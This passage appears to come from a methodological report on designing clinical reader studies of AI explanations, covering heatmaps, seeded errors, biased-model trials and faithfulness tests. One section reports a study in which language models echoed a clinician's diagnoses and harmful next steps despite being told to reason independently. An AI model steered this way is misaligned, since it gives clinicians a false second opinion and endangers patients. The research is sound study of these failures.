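Some effects of one condition can still carry over to the next when the order is balanced. A radiologist who learns from heatmaps to check the top of the lungs will keep checking there after the heatmaps are gone. Her performance without heatmaps then improves, and the study underestimates their benefit. If such learning is likely, parallel groups are safer. Showing each reader every case only once, as Solomon and colleagues did, prevents readers from remembering cases but not from carrying over habits.

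### Sequential reading

In *sequential reading*, the clinician answers alone, then sees the AI's output and answers again on the same case. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues added a third step in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They enrolled 35 neurosurgeons, including trainees, to grade gliomas (a type of brain tumour) on 25 MRI scans, and 29 finished. For each scan, the surgeon gave a grade, saw the AI's prediction and could change the grade, then saw a heatmap and could change it again.

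Surgeons averaged 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when the heatmap was added. The AI alone scored 88%. The 5.2-point gain from the prediction was statistically significant, but the further 0.8-point gain from the heatmap, equal to one more correct scan for every five surgeons, was not. Jin and colleagues concluded that the surgeons improved mainly because their answers became more like the AI's. They thought the heatmaps had not helped because they gave no reasons, context or clinical features that could expose a wrong prediction.

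The first conclusion is well supported, since the surgeons changed their answers only when they disagreed with the AI. The second is plausible, but with this design the third step would probably have been small even with a better explanation. The surgeons had already committed to an answer twice by the time they saw the heatmap. The AI was also wrong on only three of the 25 scans, so there were few errors for the surgeons to catch using the heatmap. To measure the heatmap's effect, the researchers would have needed another group that saw the prediction and the heatmap together.

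### Recording the clinician's own answer first

Sequential reading lets researchers measure reliance, because they need clinicians' first answers to calculate the adoption and retention rates. But asking for a first answer may change how clinicians behave. They may cling to that answer, and they may also study the case more carefully than they would with the AI's answer in front of them.

Kraft and colleagues tested the order of presentation by giving eight sleep professionals help from either an opaque or a transparent version of the AI, either from the start or after they had finished their own scoring. When help came afterwards, the transparent version improved the median accuracy of individual marks by about 30% over the opaque one. Help afterwards also produced better total counts of arousals, but it took longer, and most participants preferred to have help from the start. The sample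 is too small for precise estimates, but the experiment shows that the order of presentation can affect how useful an explanation appears.

An evaluator can measure this effect by asking a random half of the readers for a first answer before they see the output and showing the other half the output immediately. If both halves are about equally accurate and override the output about equally often, asking for the first answer probably did little harm.

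If clinicians will always see the output from the start in practice, a group without AI can partly replace the answers clinicians would give before seeing it. Suppose 30% of radiologists who see the AI's wrong diagnosis give that diagnosis. If 28% of radiologists without AI give it too, the AI has had little influence. If only 5% do, the AI has misled many of those who saw its diagnosis. This comparison measures the AI's influence on the group, but it can't identify which radiologists were misled.

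### An AI that has seen the clinician's answer

Clinicians' first answers create a further problem if they reach the AI. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested 21 configurations of eight language models, all from 2025 or earlier, on 61 case records from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone. The researchers then gave it the same description and a clinician's diagnoses and next steps, and told it to do its own analysis.

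The models' answers became more like the clinician's despite this instruction. A model's list had at least three diagnoses in common with the clinician's in 93.5% of runs, up from 65.8%. For next steps, the figure rose from 20.3% to 53.8%.

The effect of this on accuracy depended on whether the clinician's list included the correct diagnosis. When it did, the models included that diagnosis more often, by 20.4 points on average, although some of them were probably just repeating it. When it didn't, the models included the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 points on average. The fall was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Models also repeated harmful next steps from the clinician's list. GPT-4o repeated more than three-quarters of them in every category of severity, including steps that expert raters thought could lead to death. Telling the model that the clinician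 was uncertain restored the lost accuracy in the three models the researchers tried it on.

Lopez and colleagues call this *content steering* and warn that clinicians may find it hard to detect, because the borrowed items look like the model's own reasoning. A radiologist who types "probably an abscess" and gets back a well-argued case for an abscess may think she has a second opinion, even though the model may only have given her better arguments for her own.

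In a reader study, content steering makes the AI and the clinician agree more often than they would independently. It also means that readers can receive different outputs for the same case, even if they only describe what they see. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* reports on a study in which GPT-4.1 worked from a neuroradiologist's description of the imaging findings. With that setup, a reader who describes a scan badly may get a worse output than one who describes it well.

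Evaluators can avoid both problems by generating all outputs in advance from the case alone and withholding the readers' first answers from the model. Some products read the clinician's notes in normal use. To test these, evaluators can write the notes themselves, make some of them wrong, and use the same note for every reader of a case.

### The 2026 radiology experiment

Outputs can also differ between groups because of the explanation itself. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnosis as free text. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One had no AI, and the other three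 had advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4:

- *plain output*, a single diagnosis with little or no explanation;
- a *differential diagnosis*, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses;
- a *step-by-step rationale*, the reasoning that led to a single diagnosis.

The researchers left the model's mistakes in.

| Group | Radiologists | Cases where the AI was right | Accuracy compared with no AI | Accuracy on matched cases |
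|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | 77.6% |
| Plain output | 24 | 75% | +5.0 points | 89.6% |
| Differential diagnosis | 30 | 65% (first on the list), 80% (anywhere on it) | +2.5 points | 95.8% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 80% | +12.2 points | 94.0% |

The 12.2 points are the combined benefit of the AI and the rationale. The comparison with plain output comes closer to isolating the rationale, and it showed an advantage of 7.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). But the two groups received different diagnoses, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also changed its answers. It was right on 16 of the 20 cases instead of 15. That difference is far from statistically significant, but it still matters because the radiologists saw these diagnoses.

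The published percentages allow a rough estimate of how much the difference in model accuracy mattered. When the model was right, radiologists with rationales gave its diagnosis in 340 of 368 answers (92.4%), and radiologists with plain output did so in 320 of 360 (88.9%). These correct answers make up 73.9% of all answers in the rationale group and 66.7% in the plain-output group, a gap of 7.2 points, which is the same as the overall gap in accuracy. If the plain output had also been right in 80% of cases, and the radiologists had followed it at the same rate, their 66.7% would have been 71.1%. Up to 4.4 of the 7.2 points could therefore come from the model being right more often in the rationale group. The true share is probably smaller, because some radiologists would have solved the extra case despite a wrong output.

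Spitzer and colleagues dealt with this problem in two ways. They first ran a regression that adjusted for whether the model's diagnosis and explanation were correct. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with rationales as with plain output (P = 0.016). This is the best evidence that the rationales themselves helped. However, the regression accounts only for whether a diagnosis was right or wrong, so it would treat an absurd wrong diagnosis shown to one group as equal to a tempting one shown to another.

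They then restricted the comparison to matched cases, in which the diagnosis and the explanation were either correct in all three AI groups or incorrect in all three. The rationales had no significant effect on these cases. The article gives two accuracy figures for plain output, 89.58% and 77.60%, but the second is almost certainly a slip because it is also the figure for the group without AI. All four groups' percentages correspond to eight cases. For example, 89.58% is 172 of the 192 answers that 24 radiologists would give. On the other 12 cases, the groups received diagnoses or explanations that differed in correctness.

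Spitzer and colleagues reasonably argue that the effect disappeared because matching removed the cases where AI support made the most difference. Radiologists without AI were already right on 77.6% of the matched cases, and those with AI were close to the maximum. The rationale group was still 4.4 points ahead of the plain-output group, with a confidence interval from about −1 to 10 even before allowing for repeated answers by the same radiologists. The matched cases are therefore compatible with both no effect and the full 7.2 points. But they are also the fairest comparison in the study, and the differential diagnosis group did best on them, despite having done worst of the three AI groups in the main analysis.

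### Did the rationales help radiologists catch errors?

Spitzer and colleagues think the rationales worked by helping radiologists judge whether the model was correct. LMU Klinikum (2026), the Munich hospital where several of them work, added in a press release that short answers can encourage misplaced confidence in the AI.

If so, radiologists with rationales should have rejected more wrong diagnoses than radiologists with plain output, but they did not. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with a rationale and 30.6% with plain output. Across all wrong diagnoses, they followed 28 of 92 with a rationale (30.4%) and 34 of 120 with plain output (28.3%). Discrimination was practically the same, at 62.0 points with rationales and 60.6 with plain output. The rationales mainly made radiologists slightly more willing to follow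 the model, which was usually right.

The comparison with the differential diagnosis better supports the researchers' view. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists gave it anyway in 63.3% of cases if its explanation was correct and in 80.0% if the explanation was incorrect. But the first diagnosis was wrong on seven cases, while the rationale led to a wrong diagnosis on only four, so the two groups did not face the same errors.

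The quality of the rationale also seems to have made little difference. When the diagnosis was right, radiologists followed it in 90.8% of cases with a correct rationale and 94.0% with an incorrect one, so there is no sign that a flawed rationale made them more cautious. They may have recognised the right diagnosis themselves.

Two other features of the study limit what it can show about review. The radiologists gave no diagnosis before seeing the model's output, so "following" the model only means giving the same diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues cite earlier research in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy and late ones hardly did, so asking for a first answer might have weakened the effect they wanted to measure. The rationales were also longer than the plain outputs, averaging 189 words against 63. After adjustment for length and decision time, their advantage over plain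 output fell to 2.5 points. This adjustment may go too far, because the extra time spent reading a rationale may be part of how it helps.

The main analysis compared the radiologists' average scores, so its confidence intervals apply to new radiologists but not to new cases. The researchers also ran a model that allowed for differences between physicians and between cases, and reported consistent results. Such a model can replace a multi-reader multi-case analysis only if it lets both the difficulty and the benefit of the rationale vary from case to case.

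Spitzer and colleagues deliberately let the model's accuracy vary, because prompts also affect accuracy in real use. This is the right design for a hospital choosing between two ways of prompting a model, and the 7.2-point gain is the relevant result. But someone evaluating reviewability needs to know how much of that gain would remain if both groups had seen the same diagnoses.

### Crossing explanation with reliability

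An explanation that only makes clinicians more willing to follow the AI will help them when the AI is reliable and harm them when it is not. An explanation that helps them review the output should be most useful when the AI is unreliable. An evaluator can distinguish the two kinds of explanation by testing every explanation with both a more reliable and a less reliable AI.

In *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this design with 22 general practitioners, who had to distinguish between lung diseases such as early cancer and tuberculosis. The researchers combined four formats (decision tree, flowchart, table and highlighted text) with high or low reliability, which they set by changing how often the AI was wrong. Each doctor worked through five cases in each of the eight combinations, and the order of the combinations varied between doctors.

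Neither the format nor its interaction with the AI's reliability had a significant effect on accuracy. However, the doctors had little room to improve. They chose from only three answers and were right in 97.5% of cases with the reliable AI and 95.5% with the unreliable one. Harder cases would have made the design much more informative.

Response times were more informative than accuracy. With the decision tree, doctors took an average of 79 seconds when the AI was reliable and 107 seconds when it was not. With the table, they took 85 and 91 seconds. The decision tree may have prompted doctors to check a doubtful output more thoroughly, or it may just have been harder to understand when the diagnosis was wrong. Accuracy was too close to 100% to show which. Chu and colleagues also had no condition without an explanation, so their study compares formats but doesn't show whether any of them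 is better than none.

### Keeping the outputs identical

The simplest way to keep the outputs identical is to generate them once. For each case, the evaluators save a diagnosis and a rationale from the model, then show one group the diagnosis alone and the other group the same diagnosis with its rationale. If Spitzer and colleagues had done this, the model would have been right on the same 16 cases for both groups, and all 20 cases would have been matched.

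Removing the rationale for one group is better than asking the model to justify a bare diagnosis for the other, because a rationale produced that way would be post hoc.

To measure what an explanation contributes, evaluators should show every group the same AI outputs and vary only what clinicians see of their basis. The wording of the diagnosis, any confidence figure, the layout and the time limit should also be the same. The explanation still adds text, which evaluators can control for with a third group that sees a sham explanation of similar length. A group without AI is worth including to show how hard each case is, but it cannot show what the explanation contributed.

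## Including cases where the AI is wrong

Giving every group the same outputs does not help much if all the outputs are right, because a clinician who checks each one carefully will give the same answers as one who accepts them all without reading them.

In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), Gomez, Smith and colleagues studied 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely. Each clinician judged eight cases using the patient's age, sex, symptoms and a throat photograph. For the first four cases, they also had the Centor score, a standard checklist for estimating the probability of strep throat. For the other four, they had a prediction from a mock-up AI and one of three kinds of support: figures on the AI's general accuracy, a bar chart of how much features such as pus and redness contributed to the prediction, or similar cases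 with their diagnoses. The researchers wrote the predictions by hand and made them all correct, which the clinicians did not know.

| Support shown with the prediction | Agreed with the AI | Strep cases identified | Negative cases identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy figures | 69% | 62% | 77% |
| Bar chart of features | 63% | 60% | 65% |
| Similar cases | 76% | 62% | 90% |

Half of the cases were positive, so the average of the last two columns is the share of correct diagnoses. Apart from rounding, this share equals the first column in every row, because the AI was always right and clinicians who agreed with it were therefore right too. Clinicians did best with the similar cases, but these data cannot show whether those cases helped them judge the prediction or merely made it more persuasive.

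The study cannot show whether clinicians can tell right outputs from wrong ones either, because all the outputs were right. Clinicians overrode them in 24% to 37% of cases. Gomez and colleagues used only correct advice to keep the study short, and they recommend that later studies include different types of AI error.

### Natural and seeded errors

The simplest way to get wrong outputs for a test is to use the model's own errors. *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses* reports a trial in which 11 physicians read 16 written cases with an AI's list of ten possible diagnoses, and another 11 read the same cases without it. The list left out the correct diagnosis in eight of the cases.

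Natural errors show how the model fails in practice. But models tend to fail on hard cases, where clinicians also do badly, as they did in Solomon and colleagues' chest X-ray study. A low *catch rate* (the share of wrong outputs that clinicians override) may therefore be due to the difficulty of the cases. A comparison group working without AI shows how much the difficulty contributes.

Seeding errors lets evaluators choose the case. They can show it with a correct output to half of the readers and a wrong output to the other half, so both groups judge a case of the same difficulty. But they may invent errors that the model would never make, and the explanation may no longer match the output. If they change a score from 20% to 87% but leave the heatmap unchanged, readers can't use the heatmap to find the basis for the 87%, because it was generated for the 20%.

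It is better to induce an error in the real model than to invent one. Evaluators can, for example, enter a mistyped laboratory value or train a version of the model on skewed data, then save the wrong output and the accompanying explanation. They can also run the unaltered model on a large archive of past cases and include more of its mistakes in the test than a random sample would contain.

### Plausibility, pattern and frequency

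Evaluators can raise or lower the catch rate by choosing how obvious the errors are. One intensive care simulation used extreme and unsafe drug doses, which a doctor should be able to reject without an explanation. Plausible errors are harder to catch and do more damage. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that plausible but misleading AI explanations significantly lowered the diagnostic accuracy of 111 novice medical students. Correct explanations brought no significant gain over no explanation, and testing only those would have missed the harm from misleading ones.

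An error can also be too subtle. If a specialist with unlimited time cannot find anything wrong, a low catch rate is not evidence that the clinicians in the study understood the output poorly. A few specialists should therefore try to find each seeded error before the study begins.

Some errors are isolated slips, such as a mistyped value, and the reader has one chance to catch each. Others are systematic and recur in every patient of a certain kind. A reader could learn to spot a systematic error, which would raise the catch rate over time, but only if she saw enough of these patients and found out their true diagnoses. She probably won't learn to spot it in a study of 20 cases without feedback. A systematic error may also look sensible. If a model overestimates the likelihood of pneumonia in very old patients, a doctor may not notice, because old people do get pneumonia more often.

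The number of errors affects the share that readers catch because it changes their threshold for overriding the AI. Suppose a radiologist has the same sensitivity as the selective group in the 100-scan example (d′ = 1.32), considers accepting a wrong output as serious as rejecting a right one, and sets the best threshold for the error rate she expects. If she expects half of the outputs to be wrong, she will catch 75% of the wrong ones and reject 25% of the right ones. If she expects one in ten to be wrong, she will catch 16% of the wrong ones and reject 1% of the right ones.

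A clinician who adjusts to the error rate will reject fewer outputs when errors are rare, even if she is equally good at telling right from wrong. Real readers will not adjust so neatly, particularly when nobody tells them the error rate. But if half of the outputs in a study were wrong, its catch rate (the share of wrong outputs that readers reject) will probably still be too high for a hospital, where errors are much rarer. Evaluators should report the catch rate with d′, which measures how well readers tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the rejection rate for right outputs.

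### What readers believe about the AI

Readers form an opinion of the AI from the first few cases. Dratsch and colleagues used this in the mammogram study that Ankolekar cites. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

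| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced readers did somewhat better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced were right less than half the time. The ten correct suggestions at the start probably made readers less likely to catch the wrong ones, but the review mentions no group that went without them, so the size of their effect is unknown. Starting with a run of correct outputs is realistic for a tool that clinicians have used for months, but a random order is fairer for one that is new to the hospital.

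Telling clinicians how reliable the AI is can also affect the results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light based on how three other language models rated the accuracy of the advice. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

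A warning such as a red light is useful for patient safety if it makes physicians distrust wrong advice, but their distrust doesn't show that they reviewed the advice, because they can distrust it without knowing what is wrong with it. In a study of reviewability, a warning on an individual case would reveal the answer. General information is acceptable, ideally whatever the hospital would tell its own staff, such as the tool's published accuracy.

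If evaluators tell clinicians that an AI is 95% accurate and then make half of its outputs wrong, they are deceiving the clinicians and owe them an explanation afterwards. In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, general practitioners assessed ten skin lesions before and after seeing an AI diagnosis. The researchers presented the study as a simulation to assess the doctors' agreement with the system, then emailed them afterwards to say that the diagnoses had not always been accurate and to explain why. Evaluators should go further and list every wrong output with the correct answer, because a doctor who has seen a melanoma labelled as a harmless mole may otherwise remember it that way. They should wait until every clinician has finished, because those who know which outputs were wrong could tell colleagues who have yet to take part.

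### Errors that only the basis reveals

A clinician can catch many wrong outputs from the patient data alone. These errors belong in a study of safety, but catching them does not require reviewing the basis of the output. To test reviewability, evaluators need errors that clinicians can detect from the basis but not from the patient data alone. The lung nodule software can illustrate the difference. In each of these cases, the AI gives the nodule an 87% probability of being malignant.

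| Nodule | What the heatmap marks | What the case tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, and clearly so on the scan | Anything | The radiologist's own reading |
| Benign, but the scan is inconclusive | A surgical clip next to the nodule | Review of the basis |
| Malignant, but the scan is inconclusive | A surgical clip next to the nodule | Review of the basis |
| Benign, but the scan is inconclusive | The nodule's ragged edge | Nothing, because the basis looks sound |

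In the third row the AI is right for a bad reason. A radiologist who notices the clip has reviewed the output properly, but if she then calls the nodule benign, her accuracy falls. The unsound basis removes her reason for believing the output without making it false, which leaves her as uncertain as she was before seeing it. Readers therefore need a way to report that they cannot rely on a score, separate from their diagnosis.

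Two checks show whether a case is suitable. Clinicians who see the patient data without the AI output should disagree about the answer, and a few specialists who also see the explanation, and know there may be a fault, should be able to find it.

### The JAMA trial of biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) is the best model for such a study. This randomised trial enrolled 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. It assigned 231 to see AI predictions alone and 226 to see them with heatmaps.

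Every clinician received nine vignettes, which were short descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. Each included the patient's symptoms, physical examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each vignette, the clinician separately judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had each caused the failure. The first two vignettes had no AI predictions and served as the baseline. Three others included predictions from a standard model, and three included predictions from a systematically biased one. The last included advice from a hypothetical colleague, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

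The AI gave each diagnosis a score from 0 to 100. The registration record on Syfrah, a website that lists clinical trials, describes three biased models:

- one always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older;
- one always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more;
- one always gave a high score for COPD if the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray.

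Each clinician encountered only one of these biases, and the scores for the other two diagnoses came from the standard model. Nobody knew which model had produced a prediction. Clinicians in the heatmap group saw a heatmap for every score above 50, so the biased scores came with one.

Accuracy at baseline was 73.0%, and it changed as follows.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
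|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

With the biased model, clinicians who had heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those without (the figures in the table differ by 2.2 because of rounding). The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2.

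The design has two strengths. First, the researchers built the fault into the model, so the heatmap and the wrong score had the same cause. Second, both groups had the same patient data, so any difference between them comes from the heatmaps, even though clinicians could catch many of the errors from the laboratory results or the X-ray.

Jabbour and colleagues concluded that the heatmaps did not mitigate the harm, which slightly overstates the result. The best estimate is that heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the 11.3 points of lost accuracy, but the interval runs from a further loss to a recovery of nearly two-thirds. The trial therefore neither confirms nor rules out the researchers' hypothesis that heatmaps would restore some of the lost accuracy, though it makes a full recovery very unlikely. Even at the upper end of the interval, a hospital that relied on heatmaps to protect patients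 from a biased model would be left with over a third of the loss.

Clinicians were slightly more accurate with heatmaps, by 1.5 points with the standard model and 2.3 points with the biased one, but both differences are small enough to be chance. There is no sign that the heatmaps simply made clinicians more trusting, which should have raised accuracy with the standard model and lowered it with the biased one.

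### Heatmaps, readers or the idea

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes two of the heatmaps. On an X-ray from a patient with pneumonia, the standard model's heatmap covers an area of the lung that doctors would consider relevant. To create the age-biased model, the researchers trained a network to predict age and presented its output as a pneumonia score. On an X-ray from a patient without pneumonia, its heatmap marks features outside the lungs that relate to age, such as bone density. Some clinicians still diagnosed that patient with pneumonia.

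The second heatmap looks like a clear warning to a reader who knows about the bias, but a clinician in the trial had to notice that the bright area lay over bone, remember that pneumonia doesn't show there, and conclude that the score was worthless. Sarah Jabbour, the first author, said that the clinician has to understand "what the explanation is communicating".

The heatmaps surely contributed to the failure, because nothing in the picture shows that the score was based on age. The COPD bias must have been even harder to recognise. A filter alters the whole image, so it is hard to imagine any region that a heatmap could have marked to reveal the bias.

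AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the readers did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics, and that only 31.6% had used decision support tools before. Readers who do not know that a model can wrongly diagnose pneumonia because a patient is old have little reason to check for that error.

The idea behind the fourth criterion and similar rules is that clinicians who can see an unsound basis will discount the output. The trial hardly tested this, because it is unclear how many of the clinicians did see it. The registered outcomes are the accuracy of diagnoses and treatment choices, and none of them records what clinicians thought a heatmap meant. Three changes to the design would help to locate the fault:

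- A further group could read a sentence such as "this score rests mainly on signs of the patient's age". If these clinicians resisted the bias, the heatmaps would be to blame.
- Another group could have training in reading heatmaps and in how models go wrong. If training helped, the problem would lie at least partly with the readers.
- All groups could say what they thought the score was based on. If clinicians knew that it rested on age and followed it anyway, the idea itself would be in trouble.

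Until someone runs that trial, the heatmaps are the most likely cause. The result should not be generalized to written rationales, which can specify the property that a heatmap leaves out.

### Wrong advice from a language model

In a randomised trial in Lahore, Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues deliberately put errors into written AI advice. *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these errors. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that disrupts the signals from nerves to muscles. The AI suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease, and cited an electromyogram, a recording of the muscles' electrical activity, that the physicians had never received.

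A physician could catch this error in two ways. One who knows myasthenia gravis could recognize it from the antibodies and symptoms, and reject ALS without reading the AI's argument. One who is less sure of the diagnosis could look for the electromyogram the AI cited and find that it is not in the record. Only the second physician has reviewed the basis of the AI's output. A study designed to test whether physicians review that basis would keep the invented electromyogram and remove the antibody result.

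The trial had 44 physicians, who had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. They had 75 minutes, according to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Half of the physicians were offered advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and the other half were offered advice with no deliberate errors. The trial's registration, MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, calls for subtle errors that trained doctors should still be able to identify.

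Reviewers who did not know which group a physician belonged to scored each case as a percentage of the available points:

- 1 point for each plausible diagnosis among the physician's three leading ones;
- 1 point for each correct finding that supported or opposed a diagnosis;
- 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis, or 9 for a reasonable alternative;
- up to 1 point for each of three next steps.

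Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, compared with 73.3% for those given flawed advice. If these averages cover all six cases, and the groups did equally well on the three without seeded errors, the gap on the other three was about 23 points.

The "diagnostic reasoning score" depends mostly on the final diagnosis, although its name suggests a broader measure. An earlier registration, AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gave at most 2 points for the final diagnosis, and the later one raised this to 18. A physician who settled on ALS would therefore lose most of the points for that case, however well she had set out the evidence. This may be why scores varied more with flawed advice (a standard deviation of 30.5 points against 19.7). The points for evidence also reward the physician's own reasons for a diagnosis, so they do not show whether she examined the AI's reasons.

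NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted the AI. The rest had no chance to catch an error or be misled by one, so the flawed advice probably did more harm to those who read it than the averages suggest. When advice is optional, evaluators should record who opened it on each case and calculate the catch rate from those cases only, but keep everyone in the comparison between groups.

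As Bihorac points out, the trial cannot show how much the course helped, because everyone took it. It also cannot show that the physicians went wrong because the advice came from a machine, since nobody received the same wrong advice under a colleague's name. The result might have been similar if they had. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) reports on a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty adopted advice at nearly identical rates whether they believed it came from an AI or a human specialist. Whether physicians err because the advice came from a machine makes little practical difference to a hospital, since the patient suffers either way.

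A more important gap is that the study had no group without AI. It compared right advice with wrong advice, so the difference of 11.6 points combines the benefit of one with the harm of the other. If unaided physicians would have done as badly on the three seeded cases as those given flawed advice, the errors did no harm, and the whole difference is a benefit that one group missed. If unaided physicians would have done as well as those given error-free advice, the whole difference is harm.

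### Wrong predictions shown or withheld

Several of the *JAMA* researchers later ran an experiment that did include clinicians without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, studied what happens when a system withholds predictions that are probably wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. Developers usually estimate the benefit of such a system by simulation, assuming that clinicians who get no prediction will decide as they would without AI.

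The researchers used errors that a model made naturally. They ran the model on 45 real patients with acute respiratory failure, which gave 135 predictions for pneumonia, heart failure and COPD. They then selected 28 predictions, nearly all of them wrong, from 23 patients. They deliberately included a few correct predictions because a real system would sometimes withhold those too.

Each of the 259 clinicians judged three cases alone and then six with AI. Three of those six contained at least one of the 28 predictions. One group of 125 clinicians saw every prediction, while the other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the 28. After the three cases without AI, the second group had to confirm they understood that the message expressed no opinion about the diagnosis. All participants knew that the researchers were withholding some details of the study's purpose, which is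 an honest way to keep seeded or selected errors secret.

The table gives the results for treatment decisions on the 28 predictions.

| Condition | Correct decisions | Patients treated without needing it | Patients left untreated who needed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong prediction shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Wrong prediction withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Clinicians who saw the wrong predictions made the wrong decision half of the time. Clinicians alone were wrong on 38% of the same decisions (first row). Without this baseline, a reader might blame the AI for all of the mistakes, when the predictions account for only about 12 of every 50. The rest would probably have happened anyway, because these were hard cases.

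The first row also shows that withholding a prediction differs from having no AI. If the researchers had used the third row as their baseline, the drop caused by wrong predictions would have appeared to be 5 points instead of 12. Withholding the wrong predictions brought unnecessary treatment back to its normal level, but clinicians still left 42% of the patients who needed treatment untreated, compared with 31% when they worked alone. They may have taken a missing prediction to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. Jabbour and colleagues also suggest that the diagnoses with visible scores came to mind more easily, which made clinicians less likely to consider the others.

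Overall accuracy was 55%, not significantly below the 62% for clinicians alone, so the evidence that the type of error changed is stronger than the evidence that accuracy fell. In an exploratory analysis, clinicians who had used decision support before returned to their unaided accuracy when the AI withheld its wrong predictions, while clinicians who were new to it remained 9 points below theirs. The experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so their experience may not explain the difference.

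The cases without AI always came first, so practice or fatigue could account for part of the differences. An evaluator can avoid this by randomly assigning some clinicians to work without AI throughout. These clinicians should not see an empty box where the score would be, or any message about a model, because even being told that the AI has no answer can change what they do.

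## Checking that the explanation is true to the model and that its content matters

A radiologist can notice that a score rests on a surgical clip only if the heatmap marks the clip, and marks it because the model used it. If an explanation does not describe what drove the output, even a clinician who studies it carefully cannot learn the basis from it. An evaluator should therefore test the explanation's *faithfulness*, which is how accurately it describes what determined the output, before recruiting any clinicians. A second check needs clinicians because it tests whether they respond to what the explanation contains or merely to its presence.

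*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets four conditions for a faithful written rationale. Its steps must affect the answer, the answer must depend on the stated reasons rather than on hidden ones, the rationale must include every important factor, and the reasoning must be correct by the standards of its field. The first three apply equally to heatmaps and input rankings. The fourth does not belong in a test of reviewability, because reviewers need explanations that accurately reveal bad reasons. Barez and colleagues concede that it is not a strict requirement, since a model can reason badly.

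### Removing what the explanation names

The most direct test is to remove an input that the explanation names and see whether the output moves. For the lung nodule with a score of 87%, an evaluator would:

1. save the score and the heatmap;
2. replace the marked area with ordinary lung tissue and run the model again;
3. restore the scan, replace an unmarked area of the same size and run the model once more;
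4. compare the two changes in the score.

Suppose the heatmap marks the clip. If removing the clip lowers the score to 40%, while removing the unmarked area lowers it only to 85%, the heatmap has marked something the model used. If removing the clip barely changes the score but removing the nodule's edge lowers it sharply, the heatmap has marked the wrong thing.

The replacement has to look natural. A black square on a scan is unlike anything in the training data, so the score may change because of the square rather than the loss of what it covers. Barez and colleagues describe the same problem with deleting steps from a written rationale, where the model may behave unpredictably because it would never have produced the edited text.

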